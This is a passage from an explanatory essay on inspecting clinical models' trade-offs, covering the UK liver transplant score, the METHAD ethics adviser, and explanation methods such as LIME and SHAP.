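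In a neural network, individual weights mean even less. The network passes its inputs through layers of intermediate units, called hidden layers. A common type of unit, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the constant and all the incoming weights doubles the unit's output, and halving the outgoing weights cancels the change. After this rescaling, a lactate weight of 0.4 into the unit and a weight of 1 out of it become 0.8 and 0.5, but the model's output stays the same. This works for any positive scaling factor and any ReLU, so an auditor learns nothing from the size of a single hidden-layer weight.

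The slopes still describe what the whole network does, but they have to be worked out separately for each patient. Suppose a unit outputs 0.05 × age + 0.40 × lactate − 4 when that total is positive, and zero otherwise. For a 60-year-old with a lactate of 1, the total is −0.6, so the unit outputs zero and a slightly higher lactate makes no difference. With a lactate of 4, the total is 0.6, and one mmol/L again counts as much as eight years of age. A real network may combine thousands of these units, which switch on at different points, so two patients can have quite different trade-offs.

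### Equally accurate models with different trade-offs

The two-input example is an extreme case of a common problem. Accuracy only measures how well a model's outputs match the labels, so when factors overlap or the data are noisy, many settings of the weights do about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman pointed this out in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event (*Systemizing Multiplicity*, 2025). *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses "underspecification" for a closely related problem, in which the training procedure and data don't determine which of many equally accurate models a developer will get. Testing on more patients from the same hospital may not distinguish these models, because the same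 factors overlap in those patients too.

One way to measure the spread is to find a factor's lowest and highest importance among all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. According to *VAR* (2025), analysts have recently become able to list every such model for decision trees and for generalised additive models, in which each factor has its own curve. For neural networks, they can only take an incomplete sample of such models.

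Recent work on medical data is consistent with this, but it doesn't measure the trade-offs a clinician would want to know. *Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) retrains models on random resamples of the same data to see how far models of comparable accuracy rely on different factors. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) treats it as established that equally accurate models of gene activity differ in which genes they rely on. It cites earlier work in which changing the penalty or the optimiser, the routine that searches for the weights, changed the selected genes without a matching change in accuracy. Both papers examine which factors a model relies on. Two models could match in how much they rely on age and on lactate overall, yet trade one off against the other at different rates for a particular patient, but clinical studies of that are hard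 to find.

*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) notes that one additive model may use interactions while another performs as well with separate effects alone. For the treatment score above, this would mean that a formula with a veto and one without could perform equally well.

The trade-offs a maker reports from its one finished model may depend as much on the penalty setting used in training as on medicine. But if several models predict equally well, a hospital loses no accuracy by asking for the one whose trade-offs its clinicians can defend.

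### Predictions, causes and values

Even when every good model agrees on a weight, that weight only describes how the factor was associated with the outcome under the care patients happened to get, not what would happen if somebody changed the factor. A drug that lowered lactate by 1 mmol/L might not reduce a patient's risk, because lactate is largely a sign of the underlying problem rather than its cause. Unmeasured factors distort the weight further. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) describes itself as the first work to consider variable importance, the Rashomon effect and unmeasured common causes together, so methods that handle all three are very new.

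A predictive weight is not a value judgement either, but a hospital that allocates intensive care beds in order of score treats the two patients in the eight-year exchange as having equal claims to a bed, whether or not anyone intended that.

### The UK liver score

Britain has allocated donated livers by a formula of this kind since 20 March 2018. When a suitable liver becomes available, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each eligible adult on the waiting list. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Previously, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*).

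The score is a subtraction. One model estimates the patient's survival over five years with this particular liver, another estimates survival over five years on the waiting list, and the score is the first minus the second. The methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), gives the details. The original waiting-list model came from 4,827 registrations between 2006 and 2012, and the post-transplant model from 3,484 operations in the same years. The waiting-list model is a Cox regression, which has the form

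*S*(*t*) = *S*₀(*t*)^exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

where *S*(*t*) is the chance of still being alive at time *t*, and *S*₀(*t*) is the same chance for a reference patient. The team fitted separate models for patients with and without liver cancer, each with its own weights and its own reference patient.

The methods are public, but the trade-offs are still hard to see. A factor that shortens survival both with and without a transplant may largely cancel out in the subtraction, so nobody can read its effect on the score from either model alone. In the original waiting-list model for patients without cancer, age has a hazard ratio of 0.85, which taken alone means that the risk of death falls with age. But *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, reports that the model gives younger patients better odds of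 surviving without a transplant. Interactions between variables presumably explain the reversal, and the methods paper warns against interpreting the main effect of a variable that also appears in an interaction.

The most surprising trade-off was that having liver cancer lowered a patient's chance of being offered a liver. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* by adding cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease. The waiting-list models predicted that cancer would *improve* survival without a transplant, with a relative effect of 2.08 for a small tumour, 1.49 for a large one and 2.07 for several. Real cancer patients also rarely got livers through the score in the scheme's first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic. They were 1.58 times as likely as patients with chronic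 liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

The problem isn't obvious from the weights, because neither model has a weight for cancer. Adding a tumour to a patient's record moves her to the other model instead. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been healthier in other ways, and the service's own figures support this. In the original data, patients with cancer had a median bilirubin of 21 µmol/L, against 57 for the rest, and 4% of them were hospital inpatients, against 17%. (High bilirubin is a sign of a failing liver.) Only 660 cancer patients had complete records, and hardly any were still waiting after two years, so the five-year estimate was based on very little data. Asthma similarly appeared to be protective in a well-known pneumonia model.

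A reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues cites a published defence by Raj and colleagues. They argue that young patients with cancer tend to have more stable livers, and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That may be a good reason to rank some cancer patients lower, but it does not explain why the same patient should be expected to live longer after developing a tumour.

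### What changed when the service revised the score

Doctors on the scheme's monitoring committee had noticed the shortage of offers to cancer patients well before the *Lancet* letter, and in November 2019 the service agreed to set up a working group. NHS Blood and Transplant reports in a companion paper of the same title, also from 2021, that the group tested 14 versions of the score on the 1,194 patients registered during 2018–19. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list.

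| Version | Deaths, or removals for deterioration | Livers offered first to a cancer patient | Patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the scheme as it stood | 49 | 26 (5%) | 4,086 |
| 4: newer data, earliest reference year | 51 | 15 (3%) | 4,131 |
| 5: newer data, latest reference year | 45 | 116 (21%) | 3,740 |
| 8: older data, no reference year for cancer | 52 | 131 (24%) | 3,659 |
| 14: the version recommended | 48 | 82 (15%) | 3,886 |

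Across all 14 versions, the number of deaths and removals stayed between 42 and 52, while the share of livers offered first to cancer patients ranged from 2% to 24%. This has the same practical implication as the Rashomon effect, although that effect concerns accuracy. A committee that looked only at deaths would have had little reason to prefer one version to another, even though the choice would have mattered a great deal to cancer patients.

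Versions 4 and 5 differ only in which year of registration serves as the reference for new patients. Changing that year moves only the reference curve *S*₀ and leaves the weights on bilirubin, sodium and every other clinical factor unchanged. In a single model, this would shift all patients together, but here it moved the cancer and non-cancer curves by different amounts, and the cancer patients' share rose from 3% to 21%. The score's most consequential trade-off was in these two baseline curves, which an auditor with a table of weights might never have looked at.

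The group relied partly on its own judgements about fairness and plausibility to choose a version. It rejected versions that put cancer patients first for less than 10% of livers because it thought they gave these patients too little priority, and rejected others for giving them too much. It also replaced the observed waiting-list curves with simulated ones, built from published survival figures, because the observed curves had so few deaths after two years and did not match clinical experience. These decisions seem sensible, but the data did not dictate them. By the paper's measure, version 14 gives 200 fewer patient-years than the existing scheme, a loss of about 5%, and puts cancer patients first for 56 more livers. The patient-year figure is itself uncertain, since the group calculated it with the waiting-list model from one of the 14 candidates.

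The revision also shifted livers from younger to older patients. The number going to patients aged 17 to 49 fell from 156 in the actual allocation that year to 131 under version 14, while the number going to patients aged 60 or over rose from 213 to 252. The paper attributes the shift to fairer treatment of cancer patients, who tend to be older.

Younger patients were already at a disadvantage for a different reason, which Narayanan and colleagues trace to the five-year limit. The formula counts only survival within the first five years. For example, a 30-year-old might be expected to live 3.5 of those years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, and a 62-year-old 2 years without and 4.5 with. Their scores are the differences, 1 and 2.5, so the liver goes to the older patient, even if the younger one stood to gain three decades. The limit can't be found in the model's weights because the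 developers built it into the label. They chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the cap would understate the benefit to young people.

The five-year cap also puts estimated survival with a transplant at around 4.5 years for nearly everyone, because most patients who get a liver survive most of that period. The subtraction gives equal weight to estimated survival with and without a transplant, but the estimate with a transplant hardly varies, so the ranking depends mostly on who would die soonest without a liver.

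It is less clear how much longer younger patients have had to wait because of this. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*, citing a BBC report, says that people aged 26 to 39 used to wait an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than those over 60. It gives the later gap as 156 days in one place and more than 200 in another. However, death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups after the scheme began, so some of the livers that would previously have gone to younger patients went to older patients who had been at greater risk.

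The service began using the updated estimates on 4 October 2022, five months before the *Lancet* letter appeared. On 23 May 2023, it also set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the non-cancer models, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025). The factor had been statistically significant, and the service removed it after discussion in two committees. The same review reports mixed results. Depending on the year, between 6% and 12% of patients died or deteriorated too far for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10% to 11% before the scheme.

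The score is still in use. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from 3 October 2025, lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor, and calculates each score to five decimal places. It handles one trade-off without weights. Some patients need a transplant for reasons that the survival models capture poorly, so the software sets aside a random tenth of donors for them and ranks these patients by waiting time. The tenth matches their share of new registrations, and people can see that figure and argue about whether it is right.

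A larger redesign is under way. The service reviewed the whole scheme during 2025, and several charities used PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) to ask for a peer-reviewed calculation that patients could understand. PSC Support is a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in a person's thirties. Its response, *NLOS*, describes the review committee's September 2025 draft, which recommended a simpler score, a calculator open to patients and clinicians, an appeals process, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter, would lead the implementation with Lisa Mumford. At that point the existing score had not yet been replaced.

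### How to test a model's trade-offs

Although the liver score's methods were published, people found its oddest behaviour by running it on invented patients. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old on the liver waiting list whose case the *Financial Times* reported, used a web calculator built by a surgeon's research team to discover how the score treated people her age. A hospital can also run an opaque model on invented patients if the maker lets it enter cases.

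A good first step is for the hospital to take a dozen or so real patients, including some close to the threshold, change one factor at a time across its plausible range, and plot the score. The plots show cut-offs, flat stretches and factors that push the score in the wrong direction. Attia and colleagues did essentially this when they added cancer and left everything else unchanged.

The next step is to change two factors together and join the points with the same score. For the deterioration model at the start of this section, this gives straight parallel lines, each falling by one mmol/L of lactate for every eight years of age. For the score with benefit and refusal, the zero line curves upwards and runs off the chart at a refusal of 0.86, which shows the veto to people who would never have found it in the formula. The invented patients should resemble people the hospital might admit,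 because a strange result for a combination that never occurs has little bearing on the care of real patients.

Retraining requires the maker's help, because the hospital rarely has the training data. The maker can refit the model on resampled patients, with different random starting points and penalties, and keep the versions that are about as accurate as the original. If one mmol/L of lactate offsets between 7 and 9 years of age in all of them, the trade-off is probably a stable feature of the data. If it offsets anything from 2 to 30 years, the data do not determine the trade-off and somebody has to choose it. The liver simulations are a reason to vary reference values and other constants as well as the weights.

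Finally, clinicians should judge the exchanges as pairs of patients. Few people can usefully judge a ratio of 8, but a doctor can consider whether a 55-year-old with a lactate of 4 and a 71-year-old with a lactate of 2 are in equal danger. That is a factual question, and if the doctors doubt the answer, the hospital can check it against past outcomes, because a surprising exchange occasionally reflects a real pattern they hadn't noticed. With the antidepressant tool from the previous section, the question is whether to give up a given chance of improvement to spare a patient a given amount of weight gain. Outcome data can't settle that, and patients have at least as much right to be asked as psychiatrists.

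If the clinicians reject a trade-off, the maker may be able to change it by hand, as the transplant service did with inpatient status. The hospital then has to rerun the comparisons with groups unrelated to the original complaint. When the service gave cancer patients a fairer share of livers, most of the patients who lost out had a different disease, and many were young.

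## Inspecting an ethics adviser with learned weights

METHAD is a computer program that advises whether a treatment would be ethically right for a particular patient. The user answers questions about the patient and the treatment, and the program returns a number from 0 (strongly against treating) to 1 (strongly in favour). Meier, Hein and colleagues built it at the Technical University of Munich as a proof of concept, and describe it in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022). They don't intend anyone to use it unsupervised in the foreseeable future. METHAD is a good test of what a reader can learn from a model's weights, because the team chose its design partly so that people could see what ethical knowledge it had acquired.

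### Between deep networks and rules

The team also considered deep neural networks and explicit rules. A deep neural network can handle vague considerations that interact, but it needs a very large number of examples, and nobody can say what its individual units stand for. Explicit rules are easy to read and need few examples. Meier and colleagues objected that such rules allow only true or false, whereas ethics committees need to express degrees in between, and that a list covering every combination of circumstances would be very long and convoluted.

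They settled on a fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram of named concepts joined by weighted arrows. Bart Kosko introduced the method in 1986, and experts have typically set the weights by describing each arrow in words such as "strong positive" or "moderate negative", according to *Fuzzy Cognitive Map Applications in Medicine over the Last Two Decades* (2024). Fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with matters of degree, turns those words into numbers. In METHAD, people chose the concepts and arrows, but a training procedure set the weights.

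The compromise had a drawback. Meier and colleagues' example of an explicit rule is that doctors should follow the preferences of an adult with full capacity to consent. An earlier ethics program by Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) learned explicit rules for just one dilemma, in which competent patients refuse treatment that would benefit them. METHAD covers many more situations, but this dilemma was the one it got badly wrong in early testing.

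### The principles behind the questions

METHAD is based on four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in 1979 in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: beneficence, non-maleficence, respect for autonomy, and justice. The principles are "prima facie", meaning that each one is binding unless another outweighs it in a particular case. Beauchamp and Childress did not give the principles numerical weights, so a program that applies them has to get the weights from somewhere else.

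Beneficence is the duty to promote the patient's welfare. METHAD's inputs for it are how much the treatment might improve life expectancy and quality of life, and how likely each improvement is. Patients also use a slider to indicate whether they care more about a longer life or a better one. Non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm. Its inputs are the possible losses of life expectancy and quality of life, how likely they are, and how willing the patient is to take the risk.

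Respect for autonomy means upholding patients' right to make informed decisions about their own care. METHAD considers what the patient wants, whether they are an adult, and their capacity to decide, rated on a four-step scale from "not capable" to "fully capable". If capacity is impaired, it also considers any advance directive (the patient's earlier written instructions) and how well it fits the present situation, and the views of a surrogate and how well that person knows the patient's wishes. *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* also lists a duty under this principle to give patients information, check that they understand it and help them reach their own decision. METHAD mostly deals with whether to follow a preference the patient already has.

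The team left out the principle of justice, which requires a fair distribution of health care. Theories of fairness differ. For example, egalitarians emphasise equal access, utilitarians want the greatest total well-being, and libertarians put individual freedom first. National health systems also follow different theories, so including justice would have meant building one country's politics into the program. Leaving it out is reasonable for a pilot study, but users must then settle questions of cost and competing claims themselves. METHAD could help decide whether intensive care would be right for the 58-year-old man with fast breathing, but not whether he should get the last available bed.

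### From twenty answers to one number

The questions provide 20 facts about each case. The map has 21 concepts, called nodes, and 54 weighted connections. The three principles and the final recommendation each have a node, so at most 17 nodes are left for the 20 facts. The software presumably combines some of the facts before they enter the map, perhaps by multiplying a possible gain by its likelihood. The 54 weights would not show any trade-offs in this step, so an inspector should ask for that part of the code too.

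The calculation runs in rounds. In each round, a node multiplies the value of every node that feeds it by the weight of the connection, and adds up the results. An S-shaped function then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. In the standard form,

*a*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *T*(Σⱼ *w*ⱼᵢ *a*ⱼ(*t*)), with *T*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α*x*))

where *a*ᵢ(*t*) is the value of node *i* in round *t*, *w*ⱼᵢ is the weight from node *j* to node *i*, and α sets how steep the S is. The autonomy node, for example, combines the patient's capacity and age with other factors, and may pass its value to a node for whether to follow the patient's preference. The rounds continue until the values settle, and the recommendation is the final value of the output node. *Fuzzy Cognitive Map Applications in Medicine over the Last Two Decades* warns that some maps of this kind never settle and that the starting values can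 affect the result. Meier and colleagues report no such trouble with METHAD.

The S shape makes the weights harder to interpret. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends, so even a heavily weighted connection has little effect when the node it feeds is already close to 0 or 1.

### Learning the weights from textbook cases

To train the map, the team took 69 cases from seven published collections, aiming to reproduce the advice that clinical ethics committees typically give. They labelled each case with the solution its book suggested or, if there was none, with what the ethicists on the team thought a committee would most likely decide. They decided against using court judgments, which depend partly on legal factors that have no place in medical ethics, and public surveys, which can't convey enough clinical detail.

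Meier and colleagues acknowledge that committees are not always right. In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) explain why this limits the program. Software that reads lung scans can outperform radiologists because developers can correct its training data when later tests reveal cancers that the radiologists missed. Ethics has no such follow-up test, so a program trained on committee verdicts can at best match the committees. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also consider the training cases rather obvious, and doubt that the trade-offs in easy cases carry over to hard ones, such as whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life.

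A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, set the weights. It starts with a pool of random guesses, each a complete set of weights for the map. It runs the training cases through each guess and scores it by how close the outputs come to the labels. It then combines the best guesses, typically by taking some weights from one and the rest from another, and occasionally changes weights at random to keep the pool varied. Training stops when a guess is good enough or when many rounds, called generations, have passed without improvement. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) describes a version from 2005 that starts with 100 random guesses and runs for up to 100,000 generations.

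The team also created variations of the original cases, changing one fact in each, so that the model could be trained to recognize which facts mattered. They do not say whether the 69 cases include these variations. If they do, some test cases may have had near-copies in the training data, which would inflate the test results.

### How often it agreed with the ethicists

The team trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the remaining third. They did this for three different splits, with a similar mix of case types in each third. Because a genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten models for each split, or 30 in all. They counted an output of 0.5 or more as a recommendation to treat.

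On average, the models agreed with the labels in 92% of the training cases and 75% of the test cases. The mean error, which is the average distance between output and label, was 0.11 in training and 0.23 in testing.

| Case type | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing | Mean error in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% (± 28) | 0.25 |
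| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% (± 12) | 0.22 |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% (± 19) | 0.23 |
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% (± 15) | 0.18 |
| Request or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% (± 27) | 0.32 |
| Withholding or withdrawal of treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% (± 19) | 0.17 |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% (± 33) | 0.30 |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% (± 20) | 0.23 |

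These percentages come from very few cases. There were only three mental health cases, one in each test, so the 27% means that about 8 of the 30 models matched the label on the one case in their test. Even the overall 75% is imprecise. The 69 cases are not a random sample of ethics consultations, but even if they were, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 85%. The results also lack a comparison with a trivial rule such as "always treat", which would do quite well if most of the labels favoured treatment.

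The team points out that agreement and error measure different things. An output of 0.45 for a case labelled 0.6 counts as a disagreement because the two values fall on opposite sides of 0.5, even though they are close. An output of 0.55 for a case labelled 1.0 counts as agreement, even though the output is barely above 0.5 and the ethicists thought the case was clear.

The drop from 92% to 75% suggests that the weights partly fit the peculiarities of the training cases. Each split left about 46 of the 69 cases for training, fewer than the 54 weights to be set. Meier and colleagues say that making the recommendations robust would require hundreds more cases. Meier (2026) still reports 75% in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, and writes that clinical use would require much higher agreement.

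### The refusals it got wrong

In early testing, METHAD recommended treatment too strongly when a fully competent patient refused something that would help them a great deal. The textbook example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Most ethicists think that doctors should respect such a refusal even if the patient will die. For these patients, METHAD's outputs were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 above the labels. If the label was 0.1, the output was between 0.4 and 0.7, and an output of 0.5 or more counted as advice to treat the patient against their will.

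The fault came from the training data. In many of the cases, a treatment with large benefits and few side effects was labelled strongly in favour of going ahead. Meier adds that patients usually want such treatments, so autonomy and medical benefit supported the same decision in the vast majority of cases. As with the sepsis tick and the blood cultures, the data therefore contained very little information about which should prevail when the two conflict.

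The map's structure may have contributed. The treatment score in the previous section let a firm refusal override any benefit because one of its terms multiplied the two. A node in a fuzzy cognitive map instead adds its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an S-shaped curve. Unless the software multiplies the inputs beforehand, the map can produce an override only through the bend in these curves.

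To correct the fault, the team added variations of cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor. They report that this reduced the error, but don't say how large it was afterwards. They show an example in which the output first rises because of the medical benefit and ends up against treating. The 92% agreement for refusals in the table presumably comes from the corrected version, which would explain why the case type that caused the fault has the best score. But that score is weak evidence that the fault is gone, because there were only 11 refusal cases and the added variations were written to fix this problem.

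The team reports that they noticed the fault by comparing outputs with labels, explained it by looking at what the training cases had in common, and reduced it by adding cases. None of these steps involved inspecting the weights, so they could have done the same with an opaque model. They may have inspected the weights without reporting it, and inspection might have found the fault if they had tried it first. But a small example suggests that inspection could easily have missed it.

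### Equal weights with unequal effects

The following map is invented and much simpler than METHAD. It has two inputs, each from 0 to 1: the benefit of a treatment, *b*, and the strength of the patient's refusal, *r*. Each input feeds a node of its own with a weight of 4. The benefit node feeds the output with a weight of +2, and the refusal node with a weight of −2. With the S-shaped function *T* from above and α = 1,

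*B* = *T*(4*b*), *R* = *T*(4*r*), output = *T*(2*B* − 2*R*)

Someone who read only the weights would conclude that benefit and refusal matter equally and pull in opposite directions. The slopes give a different answer. The slope of *T* at any point is *T*(1 − *T*), so the effect of a small change in refusal, compared with the same change in benefit, has the size

*R*(1 − *R*) / *B*(1 − *B*)

because the weights and the slope of the output node cancel. For a patient with *b* = 1 and *r* = 0.25, *B* is 0.982 and *R* is 0.731. The ratio is 0.197 / 0.0177, or about 11. Refusal moves the output about 11 times as strongly as benefit, since the benefit node is on the flat part of its curve and the refusal node is not. For a patient with *b* = 0.25 and *r* = 1, benefit moves the output 11 times as strongly as refusal.

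The outputs for a patient with the greatest possible benefit are more worrying:

| Strength of refusal | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

Under METHAD's rule that 0.5 counts as approval, this map recommends treatment no matter how firmly the patient refuses. It has the same kind of fault as the early METHAD, even though its weights have the right signs and look perfectly balanced.

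An inspector who had the weights could work all this out using the calculation above. Anyone who can run the software can do the same without knowing the weights, because the calculation consists of putting patients through the map and seeing what comes out.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues hope that a program like METHAD will show how much weight it gives to autonomy and to beneficence in a case, so that a committee can reply that beneficence deserves more. That exchange would be useful, but the committee would need the slopes for that patient. In the invented map, these differ by a factor of 11 even though the stored weights are the same size. The software would have to calculate and display the slopes for each case.

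### Whether anyone can see the weights

Meier and colleagues say that people can inspect the weights METHAD has learned and compare them with what ethicists would suggest. But the weights are not listed in the text of their 2022 paper, on the project page, *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues, or in the later summary by Meier and Hein (2023), *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*. They are most likely to be in the technical companion paper by Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022), *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*. In the abstract, they describe the model as having "a high degree of interpretability" but give no values, so it is unclear whether the weights have been published.

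It is also unclear how much the weights varied between runs. The evaluation produced 30 models, each with its own 54 weights. The spreads in the results table show that performance varied, but not how much of the variation came from different training cases and how much from chance in the genetic algorithm. With so few cases, the Rashomon effect could easily be large. A hospital should therefore ask which set of weights its copy uses and how much the other sets differ.

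### What the named nodes do give

An ethicist can check whether each connection has the right sign. Greater capacity to decide should raise the value of the autonomy node, and a loss of quality of life should lower the value of the non-maleficence node. The check matters because the names don't affect training, so a node called "autonomy" could end up with weights that make it behave like something else. In a deep network, nobody would know which unit to check. The names also let the medical ethicists on the team say which concepts the map should include and which it should connect, even if they couldn't program.

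METHAD can also draw a diagram for each case that shows how the values change from round to round, which makes it easy to see which principles ended up high or low for a patient. The order of the changes is less informative than it looks, because in this kind of map an input that reaches the output through two connections takes effect a round earlier than one that passes through three. Meier and colleagues describe the program as first calculating the benefits of a life-saving treatment and then "figuring in" the competent refusal, but an early spike for benefit may reflect a shorter path rather than a judgement that benefit should be considered first.

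Finally, users can add, delete or change nodes and connections, which the team suggests as a way to adapt METHAD to local law and culture. For example, a jurisdiction where minors can consent to some treatments could remove the question about age. Deleting a question is fairly safe if the team then retrains the map, but changing one weight by hand is riskier. Suppose an ethicist wants a firm refusal to count for more in the invented map, so she strengthens the connection from the refusal node from −2 to −3. For the patient with the greatest benefit and the firmest refusal, the output falls from 0.50 to 0.27, as she intended. She might choose −4 to be safe, which lowers it to 0.12. But in this map a node with no input still has a value of 0.5, so the stronger connection also lowers the output for patients who do not refuse. With a weight of −4, a willing patient with the greatest possible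 benefit gets an output of 0.49, and the map advises against treatment.

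## Testing explanations that score each factor

METHAD's nodes have names, but many clinical models have no named nodes, or their makers keep the weights secret. Hospitals instead get a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the output. A sepsis alarm might show "lactate +0.9, breathing rate +0.4, age −0.1" beside its score. The points on the similar-looking MICAPS card are the calculation itself, but a separate program produces the alarm's list by probing the model, and doctors may misinterpret its numbers.

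### How the scores are made

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model around one patient. The program makes many altered copies of the patient's record and runs the opaque model *f* on each. It then looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

in the notation of *Interpretable multimodal machine learning for injury risk stratification in adolescent athletes*. Here *L* measures how far the outputs of *g* are from those of *f*, π makes copies close to the real patient count for more, and Ω penalises complicated models. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation.

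These coefficients are slopes, so LIME can in principle show a trade-off, but the slopes it reports depend on neighbourhood size, meaning how far the cases it fits can differ from the patient's. In the earlier treatment score, 0.6*b* − 0.2*r* − 0.5*br*, the true slopes for a patient with the greatest benefit and the firmest refusal (*b* = 1, *r* = 1) are 0.1 for benefit and −0.7 for refusal. A fit confined to nearly identical patients comes close to these values, so refusal matters about seven times as much as benefit. A fit that counts every combination of benefit and refusal equally gives 0.35 and −0.45, so refusal matters only about 1.3 times as much. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* names neighbourhood size as an important influence on LIME's results, but a clinician is unlikely to know which size the maker chose.

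For scans and heart traces, the attribution is usually a heat map, which colours the regions that contributed most. One common method, Grad-CAM, uses the last layer of an image network, which produces a set of coarse grids showing where each learned pattern occurs in the image. It weights each grid by how strongly the output responds to it, adds the grids together and keeps the positive part. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a chest X-ray network for *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* whose grids are only 10 squares by 10, so each smooth heat map comes from 100 numbers.

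A heat map highlights a region of the input but doesn't show which feature of that region the model used. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a highlighted T wave, the last bump of each heartbeat on an electrocardiogram (ECG). The model might be responding to the wave's height, shape or timing, and a cardiologist would draw different conclusions from each.

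### Shapley values for the treatment score

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, applies them to a model's inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the formula, which for factor *j* is

φⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*p* − |*S*| − 1)! / *p*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*) ]

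where *p* is the number of factors, the sum runs over every set *S* of factors that leaves out *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it knows only the factors in *S*. In other words, the program reveals the patient's facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output moves when it reveals *j*.

A model cannot run with missing values, so the program fills in the unrevealed facts from a baseline, which may be one reference patient or an average over many. With two factors, there are only two orders in which to reveal them, and the whole calculation fits in a table.

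| | Baseline *b* = 0, *r* = 0 | Baseline *b* = 0.5, *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with nothing revealed | 0 | 0.075 |
| Only benefit revealed | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Only refusal revealed | −0.2 | −0.15 |
| Both revealed | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Shapley value for benefit | +0.35 | +0.1125 |
| Shapley value for refusal | −0.45 | −0.2875 |

With the first baseline, revealing benefit first raises the score by 0.6, and revealing it second raises it by only 0.1, from −0.2 to −0.1. The average is 0.35. Refusal lowers the score by 0.2 or 0.7, for an average of −0.45. (The widest LIME fit gave the same two numbers, but that is a peculiarity of this formula.)

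Both columns are correct, since the values in each add up to the patient's score minus the baseline score (−0.1 in one and −0.175 in the other). But benefit's share shrinks by two thirds when the baseline changes, although the model and the patient stay the same. Neither column gives the trade-off, because refusal's share is 1.3 or 2.6 times the size of benefit's, whereas the slopes differ by a factor of 7. An ethics committee that saw the first column might conclude that the two considerations mattered almost equally.

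Shapley values can mislead in this way even for a linear model, because each one is the weight times the patient's difference from the baseline. The earlier deterioration model had weights of 0.05 per year of age and 0.40 per mmol/L of lactate. If the baseline is a 50-year-old with a lactate of 1, a 58-year-old with a lactate of 2 gets +0.40 for age and +0.40 for lactate. The doctor can recover the weights by dividing these values by eight years and one mmol/L, but only if the software displays the baseline. A 50-year-old gets zero for age, although another year would raise his score as much as anyone's. *v* can also be defined in more than one way, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some definitions can produce explanations that contradict what experts already know.

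### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the patient's facts that would have changed the output, such as "if her lactate had been 2, the advice would have been different." If the inputs are ordinary facts in a record, anyone who can run the software can check the explanation by entering the new value, so unfaithful explanations are easy to detect.

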